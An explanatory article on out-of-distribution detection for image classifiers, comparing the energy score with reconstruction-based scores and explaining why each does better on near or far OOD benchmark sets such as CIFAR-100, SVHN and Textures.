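# Why near and far out-of-distribution images favour different detection scores

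## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and what counts as near or far?

In machine learning, out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Most of the research deals with image classifiers. A classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the image belongs to none of them, so detecting such images requires a separate test. The test usually relies on a single score computed for each image. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores, and which one works best depends on the images. A score that works well on unfamiliar images resembling the training data may do worse than other scores on images that look nothing like it. Closely related fields include open-set recognition and anomaly detection.

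A classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, sorts images into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It cannot reject an image, so when given a leopard it spreads its confidence over those ten classes, and much of that may well land on cat or dog. It does the same with an orange, though nothing on the list looks much like one. Roughly speaking, the leopard is a near out-of-distribution image and the orange is a far one. Both examples come from Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

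### From an image to a score

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that supplied the training data, which for a classifier means that it shows one of the known classes. Otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that compares some forty detection methods on common data, gives a more precise definition for distributions over images and their labels. One distribution is OOD relative to another if almost all of its probability lies in a region where the other has almost none. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD relative to a dataset of animals because the animal data give zero density to a car together with its label. This definition doesn't allow for degrees, so a leopard and a handwritten 7 are equally outside CIFAR-10, and dividing OOD images into near and far requires a separate criterion.

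To see where a detector gets its number, follow an image through the network. A long series of layers condenses it into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, the features. The last layer multiplies the features by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant for each class. Out come the logits, one raw number per class, so ten of them for CIFAR-10. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

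p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. A detector can use values from any stage of the classifier's computation. The standard baseline, maximum softmax probability, uses only the final probabilities and treats a low top probability as a sign that the image may be out-of-distribution. Other methods use the logits or the features. A method that needs only a trained classifier is called a post-hoc detector. Such detectors are practical because they don't require changing or repeating an expensive training run.

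A detector turns any detection score S(x) into a decision by using a threshold λ. It flags the image x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ and lets it through otherwise. (Some papers flip the sign. In the OpenOOD v1.5 convention, a higher score means the image is more likely OOD.) The usual way to set the threshold, described in *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021), is to choose λ so that a high share of ID images, typically 95%, passes. This requires no OOD images, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar images will be. At the 95% setting, the detector wrongly flags one ID image in twenty.

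### AUROC and FPR95

Most comparisons use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image. Suppose three ID images score 1, 2 and 5, and three OOD images score 3, 6 and 8. The OOD image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except the pair scoring 3 and 5, so the AUROC is about 89%. Perfect separation would give 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

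With the same detector and the same three ID images, a different set of OOD images might score 0, 3 and 4. The first scores higher than none of the ID images, and the other two each score higher than two of them. That is four wins out of nine comparisons, or 44%, slightly worse than guessing. An AUROC therefore depends on the trained model and the particular pair of image sets as well as the detector. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so two detectors can be compared even if their scores are on very different scales.

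The other common metric, FPR95 (FPR stands for false positive rate), does fix a threshold, but papers disagree about which group is "positive". Huang and Li count ID images as positive. With 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, they would set the threshold so that 950 ID images pass. If 300 OOD images also pass, FPR95 is 30%. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive, so they would lower the threshold until the detector catches 950 OOD images. If it also flags 400 ID images, FPR95 is 40% for the same scores. The first edition of *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counted ID images as positive, while the second counted OOD images as positive. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the groups and flipping the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

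### Two ways to be unfamiliar

A sharp, well-lit photograph of a leopard, taken with the same camera as the training photographs of cats, shows semantic shift because only the class is new. A blurry photograph of a dog, where dogs are a training class, shows covariate shift, which is a change in style, source or image statistics but not in class. The OpenOOD definitions still count the blurry photograph as ID, so a detector that flags it has made a mistake.

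Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue for separating semantic changes from other changes, because in practice a model should be robust to camera and compression artefacts but flag a new kind of object. What counts as semantic depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in it is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object recogniser should still identify the bed despite its odd surroundings.

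Benchmarks make it hard to separate differences in content from differences in appearance, because the easiest way to get out-of-distribution images is to take them from another dataset. Street photographs of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in content, but also in colour, layout and texture, and a score can tell the two datasets apart by appearance alone.

Ahmed and Courville fitted a mixture of three Gaussian distributions to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 and used the likelihood of a new image as the score. Although this model does not represent objects, it reached an average precision of about 97% or more on four of five OOD test sets then in common use. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds. They preferred it to AUROC because AUROC takes no account of how rare anomalies are. The exception was a set made up largely of plain,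 uniform patches cut from scenes, on which the model reached 58%. They then held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time as the anomaly, so that the OOD images came from the same collection as the ID ones. Average precision fell to 11%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

### Where "near" and "far" come from

Zhang and colleagues credit Ahmed and Courville with the near/far grouping, though the earlier paper uses the terms semantic and non-semantic shift and doesn't use near and far in this sense. Winkens and colleagues use near OOD to mean that the ID and OOD distributions are meaningfully similar, and far OOD to mean that they are unrelated. They give the example of a system that detects diseases, which will often encounter patients with atypical combinations of diseases (near) and much less often a completely broken sensor (far). They also proposed a graded measure of similarity, the confusion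 log probability, and used it to rank another dataset's classes by their resemblance to CIFAR-10, with leopard towards the near end. Later benchmarks have mostly used the two words without the scale.

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) gives a clear example. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class sister dataset of CIFAR-10, images of house-number digits are far and the ten classes of CIFAR-10 are near. The near task is hard for people too. Fort and colleagues tried picking out CIFAR-10 images from a mixture of the two datasets, which required remembering only ten classes, and estimated a human AUROC of 96%.

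The first version of OpenOOD defined near sets as differing from the ID data only semantically, and far sets as also having an obvious covariate shift. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) makes a similar distinction. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near sets more loosely, as semantically or visually closer to the known classes. These definitions usually agree on the popular datasets, but they are not equivalent. For example, a pencil drawing of a leopard would be near CIFAR-10 in subject but far from it in style.

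### The benchmark sets

OpenOOD v1.5 provides the most important datasets for comparing scores. The in-distribution (ID) data in its larger benchmark is ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

| ID data | Group | OOD set | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | CIFAR-100 | Small photographs in 100 other classes, among them fish, flowers, insects and household devices |
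| CIFAR-10 | Near | Tiny ImageNet | Objects from 200 ImageNet classes, minus 1,203 images that overlap with CIFAR |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | MNIST | Handwritten digits |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | SVHN | House numbers in street photographs |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | Textures | 5,640 images of 47 kinds of pattern, such as stripes |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | Places365 | Scenes, minus 1,305 images that overlap in meaning |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | SSB-hard | 49,000 images in 980 ImageNet-21K classes close in meaning to the known ones |
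| ImageNet-1K | Near | NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes, free of ImageNet-1K objects |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | iNaturalist | 10,000 photographs of plants from 110 classes absent from ImageNet-1K |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | Textures | The same pattern images as above |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | OpenImage-O | 17,632 varied photographs from a general image collection |

SSB-hard, one of the two near sets for ImageNet, comes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark that Vaze, Han and colleagues introduced in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021). ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree, where an elephant is also a placental, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. Vaze and colleagues took classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection that are missing from ImageNet-1K, and added up each one's distances through the tree to all the known classes. They kept the classes with the smallest totals for the hard split. These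 distances measure how close the classes are in meaning, regardless of what the images look like.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found, in *In or Out?*, that in some widely used OOD sets more than half of the images they sampled contained an ImageNet-1K object. To build NINCO, they therefore checked every candidate image themselves and removed any in which such an object was even partly visible. Some decisions required fine distinctions. For example, the northern elephant seal counts as OOD partly because it has no external ears and so isn't a sea lion, which is a known class. OpenImage-O was also filtered by hand, and it keeps the natural mix of subjects in its source collection. It comes from *ViM* (2022), which introduced a detection score of the same name.

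For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sorted the out-of-distribution sets into near and far by content. The near sets show particular objects, as CIFAR-10 does, and CIFAR-100 comes from the same parent collection, which keeps covariate shift between the two small. The far sets show digits, patterns and scenes, which differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level statistics. ImageNet-1K covers so much of the visual world that sorting by content becomes ambiguous, so they labelled the sets on which existing detectors did worse "near" and the easier ones "far". "Near" on ImageNet therefore means something closer to "difficult". The 2022 edition counted only Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far for ImageNet, but iNaturalist and OpenImage-O have since moved from near to far.

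OpenOOD v1.5 averages AUROC over the sets in each group, so every detector gets one near figure and one far figure. The contrast between these figures is easiest to follow with two kinds of score. The energy score is computed from the logits and is high when no class has strong evidence. A reconstruction score measures how badly a model fitted to ID data rebuilds an image or its features. Often one of these scores does better on near sets, such as CIFAR-100 and SSB-hard, and the other does better on far sets, such as SVHN and Textures. Far sets might be easier for both scores, but that alone would not reverse their ranking. The classifier and the ID test images are the same in both comparisons and only the OOD images change, so the reversal must come from how each score responds to those images.

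## How does the energy score work, and which inputs does it miss?

The energy score condenses all of a classifier's logits into one number. For an image x and a classifier with K classes, it is

E(x) = −T log [exp(f₁(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T)]

Here f_k(x) is the logit for class k, log is the natural logarithm, and T is a positive constant called the temperature, normally 1. One large logit is enough to make the sum large and the energy low. The energy is high only when every logit is small, so a detector treats high energy as a sign that the image is OOD. The name comes from physics, where a system is more likely to be in a low-energy state than in a high-energy one.

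### Energy and softmax probability

If three classes have logits 10, 3 and 3 and T = 1, the exponentials are about 22,026, 20 and 20. They sum to about 22,067, so the energy is −10.002. The largest logit alone would give −10, so the other two classes lower the energy by only about 0.002. In general, for K classes at T = 1, the energy is at most −f_max, where f_max is the largest logit, and at least −f_max − log K. It is close to the upper limit when one class dominates and reaches the lower limit when all the logits are equal. The gap between the limits is log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

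The maximum softmax probability, p_max, is exp(f_max) divided by the same sum of exponentials. Taking logarithms gives

log p_max(x) = f_max(x) + E(x)

The softmax baseline therefore amounts to the energy plus the largest logit, and adding that logit cancels the effect of the logits' overall level. Subtracting 6 from every logit in the example leaves all three probabilities unchanged but raises the energy by 6.

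| Logits | Top probability | Energy at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 3, 3 | 0.998 | −10.0 |
| 4, −3, −3 | 0.998 | −4.0 |
| 10, 10, 3 | 0.500 | −10.7 |

The softmax baseline doesn't distinguish the first two rows, while the energy score rates the second as much more likely to be OOD. In the third row two classes have equally strong evidence, as they might in a photograph of a cat beside a dog. The top probability drops to a half, which suggests an OOD image, but the energy is the lowest in the table, which suggests a familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) traces this difference to the sign of one term. Evidence for classes other than the top one makes an image look more familiar under the energy score and less familiar under the softmax score, and a detector that uses only the largest logit ignores it. Of the three scores, softmax worked best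 for ResNet-50d, energy for MobileNetV3 and the largest logit for a Swin Transformer.

Real photographs of several objects don't always behave like the third row. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked at ImageNet photographs where human annotators had accepted more than one label. These images looked more uncertain than other ID images under various scores, and logit-based methods separated them from unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

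The temperature T matters less than it might seem. As T approaches zero, the energy approaches minus the largest logit. At very high T, the energy is approximately −T log K minus the average logit, where K is the number of classes, so one large logit among many has little effect on it.

### The 2020 experiments

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the score as a direct replacement for softmax probability. Its example uses a WideResNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from SVHN received top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The first two rows of the table show a similar pattern.

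Their main experiment compared the two scores on the same trained network, using six OOD test sets. With the threshold set so that 95% of CIFAR-10 test images passed, the average share of OOD images that also passed fell from 51% with softmax to 33% with energy. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the share fell from 80% to 74% and the AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%. Raising the temperature T, up to 1,000, made the energy score worse on the CIFAR-10 network, so they recommended leaving T at 1.

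The CIFAR-10 results were mixed on two of the six sets, Textures and SVHN. Energy let fewer Textures images through at the 95% threshold (53% against 59%), but its AUROC was also lower (85.2% against 88.5%). SVHN showed the same pattern, with a smaller drop in AUROC. Both Textures results can hold only if the images that got through often had lower energy than ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so moving the threshold a little would not catch them.

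Textures, SVHN and Places365 belong to the far group for CIFAR-10 in today's OpenOOD benchmark. The other three sets, iSUN and two versions of LSUN, contain scenes, so they resemble Places365 more than a near set. Zhang and colleagues note that most OOD sets in the earlier literature fall into their far category. CIFAR-100, a near set, appears only in Liu and colleagues' comparison with generative models, where energy reached an AUROC of 87%. They gave no softmax result for the same network there, so their results support energy over softmax for far images but provide little evidence about near ones.

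Later figures make the advantage look smaller still. In *AOE* (2026), which uses OpenOOD v1.5 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the near AUROC is 88.0% for softmax and 87.6% for energy, and the far AUROC is 90.7% and 91.2%. These gaps are about as large as the reported spread. Energy has the worse FPR95 in both groups, at 61% against 48% for softmax on near sets and 42% against 32% on far ones. This may not contradict the 2020 result, because if *AOE* keeps the OpenOOD v1.5 convention for FPR95, its figures give the share of ID images wrongly flagged. A minority of OOD images with very low energy would raise that share, because the threshold has to drop far enough to include most of them.

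### Low energy is not the same as high probability

An energy-based model usually means a generative model that assigns each image a probability density proportional to exp(−E(x)). In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a classifier's logits can define such a density, with the energy given above at T = 1. Liu and colleagues went further and described an ordinary classifier's energy as aligned with the density of its inputs. If so, high energy would mean an image was improbable under the training distribution.

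Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. For an image whose true class is y, the training loss is −log p_y(x), which equals −f_y(x) − E(x). Adding a constant to every logit shifts the energy but leaves the loss unchanged, because the two terms change by equal and opposite amounts. The constant can differ from image to image, so two classifiers could give identical probabilities on every image and still rank those images by energy in completely different orders.

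In practice, training tends to lower the energy of familiar images. Liu and colleagues explain that each training step raises the logit of the correct class, and the energy falls as the largest logit rises. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) give another reason in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. For each feature, their network's class weights add up to almost zero, because the weights start small and training keeps shrinking them. If the logits have no large constant term, they also add up to about zero, so the network can't be confident in one class without giving it a clearly positive logit.

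Grathwohl and colleagues trained a model, JEM, to learn a density. JEM adds a second objective to the classification loss, which lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model itself. The sampling makes training slower and less stable. The learned density was also a worse detector than the energy of an ordinary classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, JEM's density had an AUROC of 67% on both SVHN and CIFAR-100, while Liu and colleagues report 91% and 87% for the classifier's energy. Glow, another generative model in the JEM comparison, had an AUROC of 5% on SVHN, meaning it nearly always gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs.

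### What makes a logit large

The energy is low when some logit is high, so the score's mistakes come down to how an image gets a high logit. If z is the image's feature vector and w_k holds the weights for class k, the logit is

f_k(x) = ‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k + b_k

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, θ_k is the angle between z and w_k, and b_k is a constant for the class. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses this split to separate how strongly the features respond from how well they match a class. Suppose the weight vector has length 2 and the constant is zero. A feature vector of length 5 with a cosine of 0.8 gives a logit of 8, but so does one of length 10 with a cosine of only 0.4. A long feature vector can make up for a poor match.

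The feature vector is usually shorter for unfamiliar objects. Vaze and colleagues found this difference in the average lengths for unknown and known classes, and length alone worked very well as a detection score. To see what was missing from the shorter vectors, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features with values above 1. Images of the known classes had about ten such features on average, and images of the other four classes had about six.

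Their familiarity hypothesis is that logit-based scores detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. To test it, they trained a classifier on eight object classes from the PASCAL dataset and held out seven more. They blurred the object in each known image to find which features depended on it. Then they measured how much each feature contributed to the fall in the largest logit when the network was given an image of a held-out object. Nearly all the variation between images came from features that normally respond to a known object and add to its logit. The experiment used the largest logit, but the energy stays so close to it that the same explanation should apply.

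The energy also depends on which class an image matches. *TriScore* (2026) reports that some classes get larger logits than others on ID images, even when the evidence for the particular image is no stronger. A mediocre match to one class can therefore produce a lower energy than a good match to another. To correct for this, *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

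A change in the features doesn't affect the energy if it is at right angles to every class's weight vector, because all the logits stay the same. A network with 512 features and ten classes has at least 502 independent directions like this. The residual used by one type of reconstruction score can reflect changes in these directions, and ViM combines the residual's length with the energy.

### Near images with real evidence for a known class

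CIFAR-10 has a dog class but no wolf class. A wolf has a muzzle, pointed ears and thick fur, so many of the features that respond to dogs also respond to wolves. The dog weights turn those responses into a large logit, which makes the energy low. Differences such as the wolf's longer legs or narrower chest raise the energy only if they reduce the logits.

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". It also occurs in the PASCAL experiment, where the known classes included dog and the held-out ones included cat. In the held-out images that the detector scored as least novel, the familiar features contributed more to the largest logit than they did in an average known image. Any threshold on the largest logit that caught those images would also flag a great many known ones.

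An image that contains both a known object and a new one can cause the same miss. Dietterich and Guyer point out that the known object produces a high logit, so the new one goes unnoticed. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately.

How much another score could help depends on where the network lost the information. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on only the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because the training task didn't require the network to tell them apart. Even a score based on distances between features had an AUROC of 54%. The logits are computed from those features, so the energy score could hardly have done better.

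In other cases the features differ, but the logits don't reflect the difference. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) splits each feature vector into a part along the predicted class's weights and a remainder. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the energies of ID images overlapped with those of ImageNet-O, a set of images from unfamiliar classes. The direction of the remainder separated the two groups better. For example, an image of a wolf might produce as large a dog logit as an image of a dog but have a different remainder.

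### Unusual images with large logits by accident

A classifier learns weights that work for the feature values in its training data. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with trucks and its weight for the truck class is 0.05. If the feature's value never exceeds 2 on training images, it adds at most 0.1 to the truck logit. On an unusual image where the value reaches 60, it adds 3. *COSTARR* (2025) describes this mechanism, in which a small weight suppresses an irrelevant feature only while the feature's value stays within its normal range.

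The mistake can also arise without extreme values, because a classifier only needs features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish CIFAR-10 automobiles from trucks and tested it on dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. The dog pictures evidently contained the features the network used to identify trucks.

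Larger networks have similar trouble. Li and colleagues tested four logit-based scores, including energy, on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When the threshold accepted 95% of ID images, each score also accepted between 52% and 66% of the Textures images. For the largest network they tested, the range was 33% to 48%. All the logit-based scores were near chance on the "striped" patterns in Textures. This may be partly because ImageNet has a zebra class and stripes are real evidence for a zebra, so a far image can also be missed for the same reason as the wolf.

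*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), does not reliably become unsure, however far an input is from the training data. A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the whole network is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, each with its own linear formula.

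Now take an image x and multiply every pixel by a growing number α. This traces a straight ray away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't come back to it, and since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one for good. From then on, each logit has the form

f_k(αx) = α s_k + a_k

where s_k and a_k are constants for that ray and region. Unless two classes tie for the largest slope s_k, the gap between the top class and the rest grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues showed that this holds for almost every starting image, provided that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in the region.

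The theorem is about softmax confidence, and what it implies for the energy score depends on the signs of the slopes. If the largest slope is positive, the energy falls without limit and the input looks ever more familiar. If all the slopes are negative, the energy rises without limit and the detector catches the input, even though the softmax probability still approaches 1. Networks like Dietterich and Guyer's usually fall into the first case. Their class weights nearly sum to zero, so the slopes do too, and the largest must be positive unless all are close to zero. Liu and colleagues cited the theorem as a reason to abandon softmax probability, but for such networks it is an argument against energy too.

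Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so a real image can't be scaled up indefinitely along the ray. This keeps its logits bounded, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. To test how much protection the pixel limits give, they scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor was 8.1. When they forced the scaled noise back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the noise images, so the limits don't prevent confident mistakes.

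Far images that nobody has manipulated in this way cause less extreme errors. The same CIFAR-10 network had an average top probability of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on SVHN and 0.76 on CIFAR-100. It was less confident on both unfamiliar sets, but slightly more confident on the house numbers in SVHN than on the animals and objects in CIFAR-100.

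## How does a reconstruction score work, and which inputs does it miss?

The energy score needs a classifier, but a reconstruction score can work without any classes. The idea is to train a model to copy ID images under conditions that make copying hard, and then to measure how badly it copies a new image. If R(x) is the model's copy of an input x, the usual score is

S(x) = ‖x − R(x)‖²

or the same quantity divided by the number of pixels, which is the mean squared error.

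The method assumes that a model fitted only to ID data rebuilds ID inputs better than other inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of detectors for reinforcement learning, traces early evidence for this to a 2014 paper by Sakurada and Yairi. The assumption sounds plausible because a model that can keep only part of the information in an image does best by keeping what varies among its training images and filling in the rest from what they have in common. On an unfamiliar image, the filled-in part should be wrong.

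Training lowers the reconstruction error on ID images but does nothing to raise it on other images. According to *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), the error would ideally rise steadily as the density of the training data falls. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, and *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) reports that researchers still don't understand well when they can assume the error behaves this way.

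### Pixel autoencoders

The oldest version of the score in neural networks uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If the bottleneck, the narrow stage that holds the code, has room for only 200, the decoder can't reproduce every possible image, so training favours codes that preserve the differences between training images.

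The size of an autoencoder's bottleneck is hard to choose. If the bottleneck is too narrow, the autoencoder reconstructs even ID images badly, and if it is too wide, the autoencoder can copy any image. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, found no setting that worked for every pair of datasets. In one test, they used a memory autoencoder, which rebuilds each image from a stored set of typical codes. With images of clothing as the ID data and handwritten digits as the OOD data, a deeper version with a larger memory raised the AUROC from 57% to 92%. With house numbers as the ID data and CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD data, the same change lowered it from 99% to 89%.

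Their plain autoencoder, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the house numbers of SVHN, had an AUROC of 3% because it nearly always rebuilt house numbers better than CIFAR-10 photographs. With the two datasets swapped, the AUROC was 99%, so flipping the sign of the score would fix the first result but ruin the second. When the score also included a measure of how unusual the code was, the AUROC on SVHN rose only to 4%.

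### Diffusion models

Graham and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed bottleneck with noise. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, and people mostly use it to generate new ones. To make a noisy version of an image x, take

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where ε is random Gaussian noise and a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t increases. At a_t = 0.64, for example, the result is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. The model then removes the noise step by step, and the difference between its output and the original image is the reconstruction error.

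A little noise hides only fine detail, so the copy stays close to the original. With a lot of noise, almost nothing of the original survives, so the model produces a new image like those in its training data. The noise thus acts as a bottleneck, which can be tightened or loosened without retraining the model.

The detector reconstructs the image from each of 100 noise levels, spread evenly over a schedule of 1,000 steps. It compares each reconstruction with the original using the mean squared error between pixels and LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity that passes both images through a separate network, AlexNet, and compares the resulting features. This gives 200 errors per image. To put them on a common scale, the detector takes the mean and standard deviation of each error on held-out ID images, then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The final score is the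 average of the 200 results. A fast sampling method reduces the number of runs of the denoising network from 50,500 per image to 5,050, which is still slow.

The useful noise levels are in the middle of the range. For a model trained on house numbers, copies of other house numbers still resembled the originals when the noising stopped at step 500 or 600. Copies of OOD images began to differ from the originals after step 100 and barely resembled them by step 400. Beyond about step 700, the model mostly generated new images regardless of the input.

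The table gives some of the 2022 results as AUROC percentages. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces, and the scores in the likelihood column come from the generative model Glow.

| ID data | OOD data | Autoencoder | Glow likelihood | Diffusion, pixel error only | Diffusion, both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.2 | 6.1 | 40.2 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 75.3 | 52.3 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
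| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 2.7 | 5.9 | 77.5 | 100 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 42.1 | 67.4 | 86.3 | 99.0 |

Most of the rise from 3.2% to 97.9% in the first row came from LPIPS, which compares images through another network's features, rather than from the diffusion model itself. With pixel error alone, the diffusion model was still worse than guessing, but it reached 98.5% with LPIPS alone. On faces, LPIPS did worse than pixel error, at 50.5% against 70.3%.

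Graham and colleagues didn't test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the standard near pair. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) reran their method in *DUO* and got an AUROC of 94% on SVHN but only 62% on CIFAR-100. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, report 52% on CIFAR-100 for the same method and just 8.5% on SVHN, which contradicts the other two results. In their comparison, SVHN seems to get low errors whichever dataset counts as ID, much as it would under a plain pixel error, so the contradiction may come from a difference in how they measured the error. Their own detector uses the size of the model's noise predictions, and how quickly they change between noise levels, instead of reconstruction. It reached 95% on SVHN and 55% on CIFAR-100.

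### Why the copies can be too good

Javid and colleagues derive a formula for the average error that explains both kinds of miss. Fix one noise level and imagine two ideal denoisers, one for the ID data and one for the OOD data. An ideal denoiser outputs the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. No denoiser has a lower average squared error on its own data. The detector uses only the ID denoiser, and

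average OOD error − average ID error = (V_OOD − V_ID) + M

Here V_ID is the ID denoiser's average error on ID images, and V_OOD is the average error that the OOD denoiser would make on OOD images. Each measures how hard a dataset is to denoise, even with the right model. M is the average squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs on noisy OOD images, so it is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser. V_OOD and M add without a cross term because the OOD denoiser's errors average to zero for any given noisy image.

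The penalty M is never negative, but V_OOD − V_ID can be negative enough to outweigh it. Suppose ID images have an average error of 10, while the OOD images are so simple that their own denoiser would have an average error of only 4. If using the wrong denoiser adds a penalty of 2, the OOD error is 6, so the OOD images look more familiar than the ID ones.

House numbers behave like this because they often consist of a few strokes on a smooth background, which is easy to recover from noise. Javid and colleagues trained a separate denoiser on SVHN to estimate the terms of the formula, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in turn as the ID data. The penalty offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage SVHN gets from being easier to rebuild, depending on the pair and the noise level, compared with a third in the example above. The same reasoning fits the reversed pair in the table, where the model is trained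 on SVHN. CIFAR-10 photographs are harder to rebuild than house numbers, so both parts of the formula raise the OOD error. Graham and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their autoencoders, which worked better when the ID data had simpler textures than the OOD data.

For a near image, both parts are probably small. A leopard photographed in grass has fur, legs and a blurred green background, all of which are common in CIFAR-10. A denoiser trained on CIFAR-10 can restore most of these details as well as one trained on leopards, so the penalty is low. The leopard is also about as complex as a cat, so it is about as hard to reconstruct. The AUROC is therefore not far above 50%. Upside-down photographs are a clearer case because they keep every colour and texture of the originals. When Graham and colleagues turned CIFAR-10 images upside down and treated them as OOD, their full method reached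 an AUROC of only 63%.

An unfamiliar image can also fall between two groups of familiar ones. Javid and colleagues analyse data in which the ID points lie on two parallel sheets and the OOD points lie on a third sheet halfway between. With enough noise, a point could have come from either ID sheet, so the denoiser's best estimate is the midpoint. That estimate is wrong for every ID point but nearly right for the OOD points, which therefore have the lower error. With little noise, the denoiser can identify the correct ID sheet, and ID points have the lower error.

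Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, found something similar with real digits. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten zeros and ones. Decoding a point between the two clusters of codes gave a blend of both digits, which the autoencoder rebuilt with an error of 0.022, while the smallest error on any training image was 1.61. They deliberately searched for such an image, and how easily they found one depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. Still, a detector's users have no OOD data to check against, so they can't easily know whether a particular autoencoder has this flaw.

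### The same mistake in likelihoods

Generative models that compute a probability density also make this mistake with simple images, as Glow did in the comparison with JEM. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) reported the failure for CIFAR-10 and house numbers in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* It was surprising at the time because a density seems like the right tool for finding unlikely inputs. Graham and colleagues note that several types of generative model share the problem, and the 6.1% in the table is another example of it.

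The likelihood and autoencoder columns also agree on the reversed pair, both at 99%. Likelihood and reconstruction error may produce this result through different mechanisms, but both depend strongly on how simple an image is. Researchers have tried to correct likelihoods by dividing out a measure of image complexity, or by flagging unusually high values as well as unusually low ones. Graham and colleagues tested the second method, called a typicality test. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it raised the AUROC on SVHN from 6% to 89% but lowered it on CelebA from 52% to 40%.

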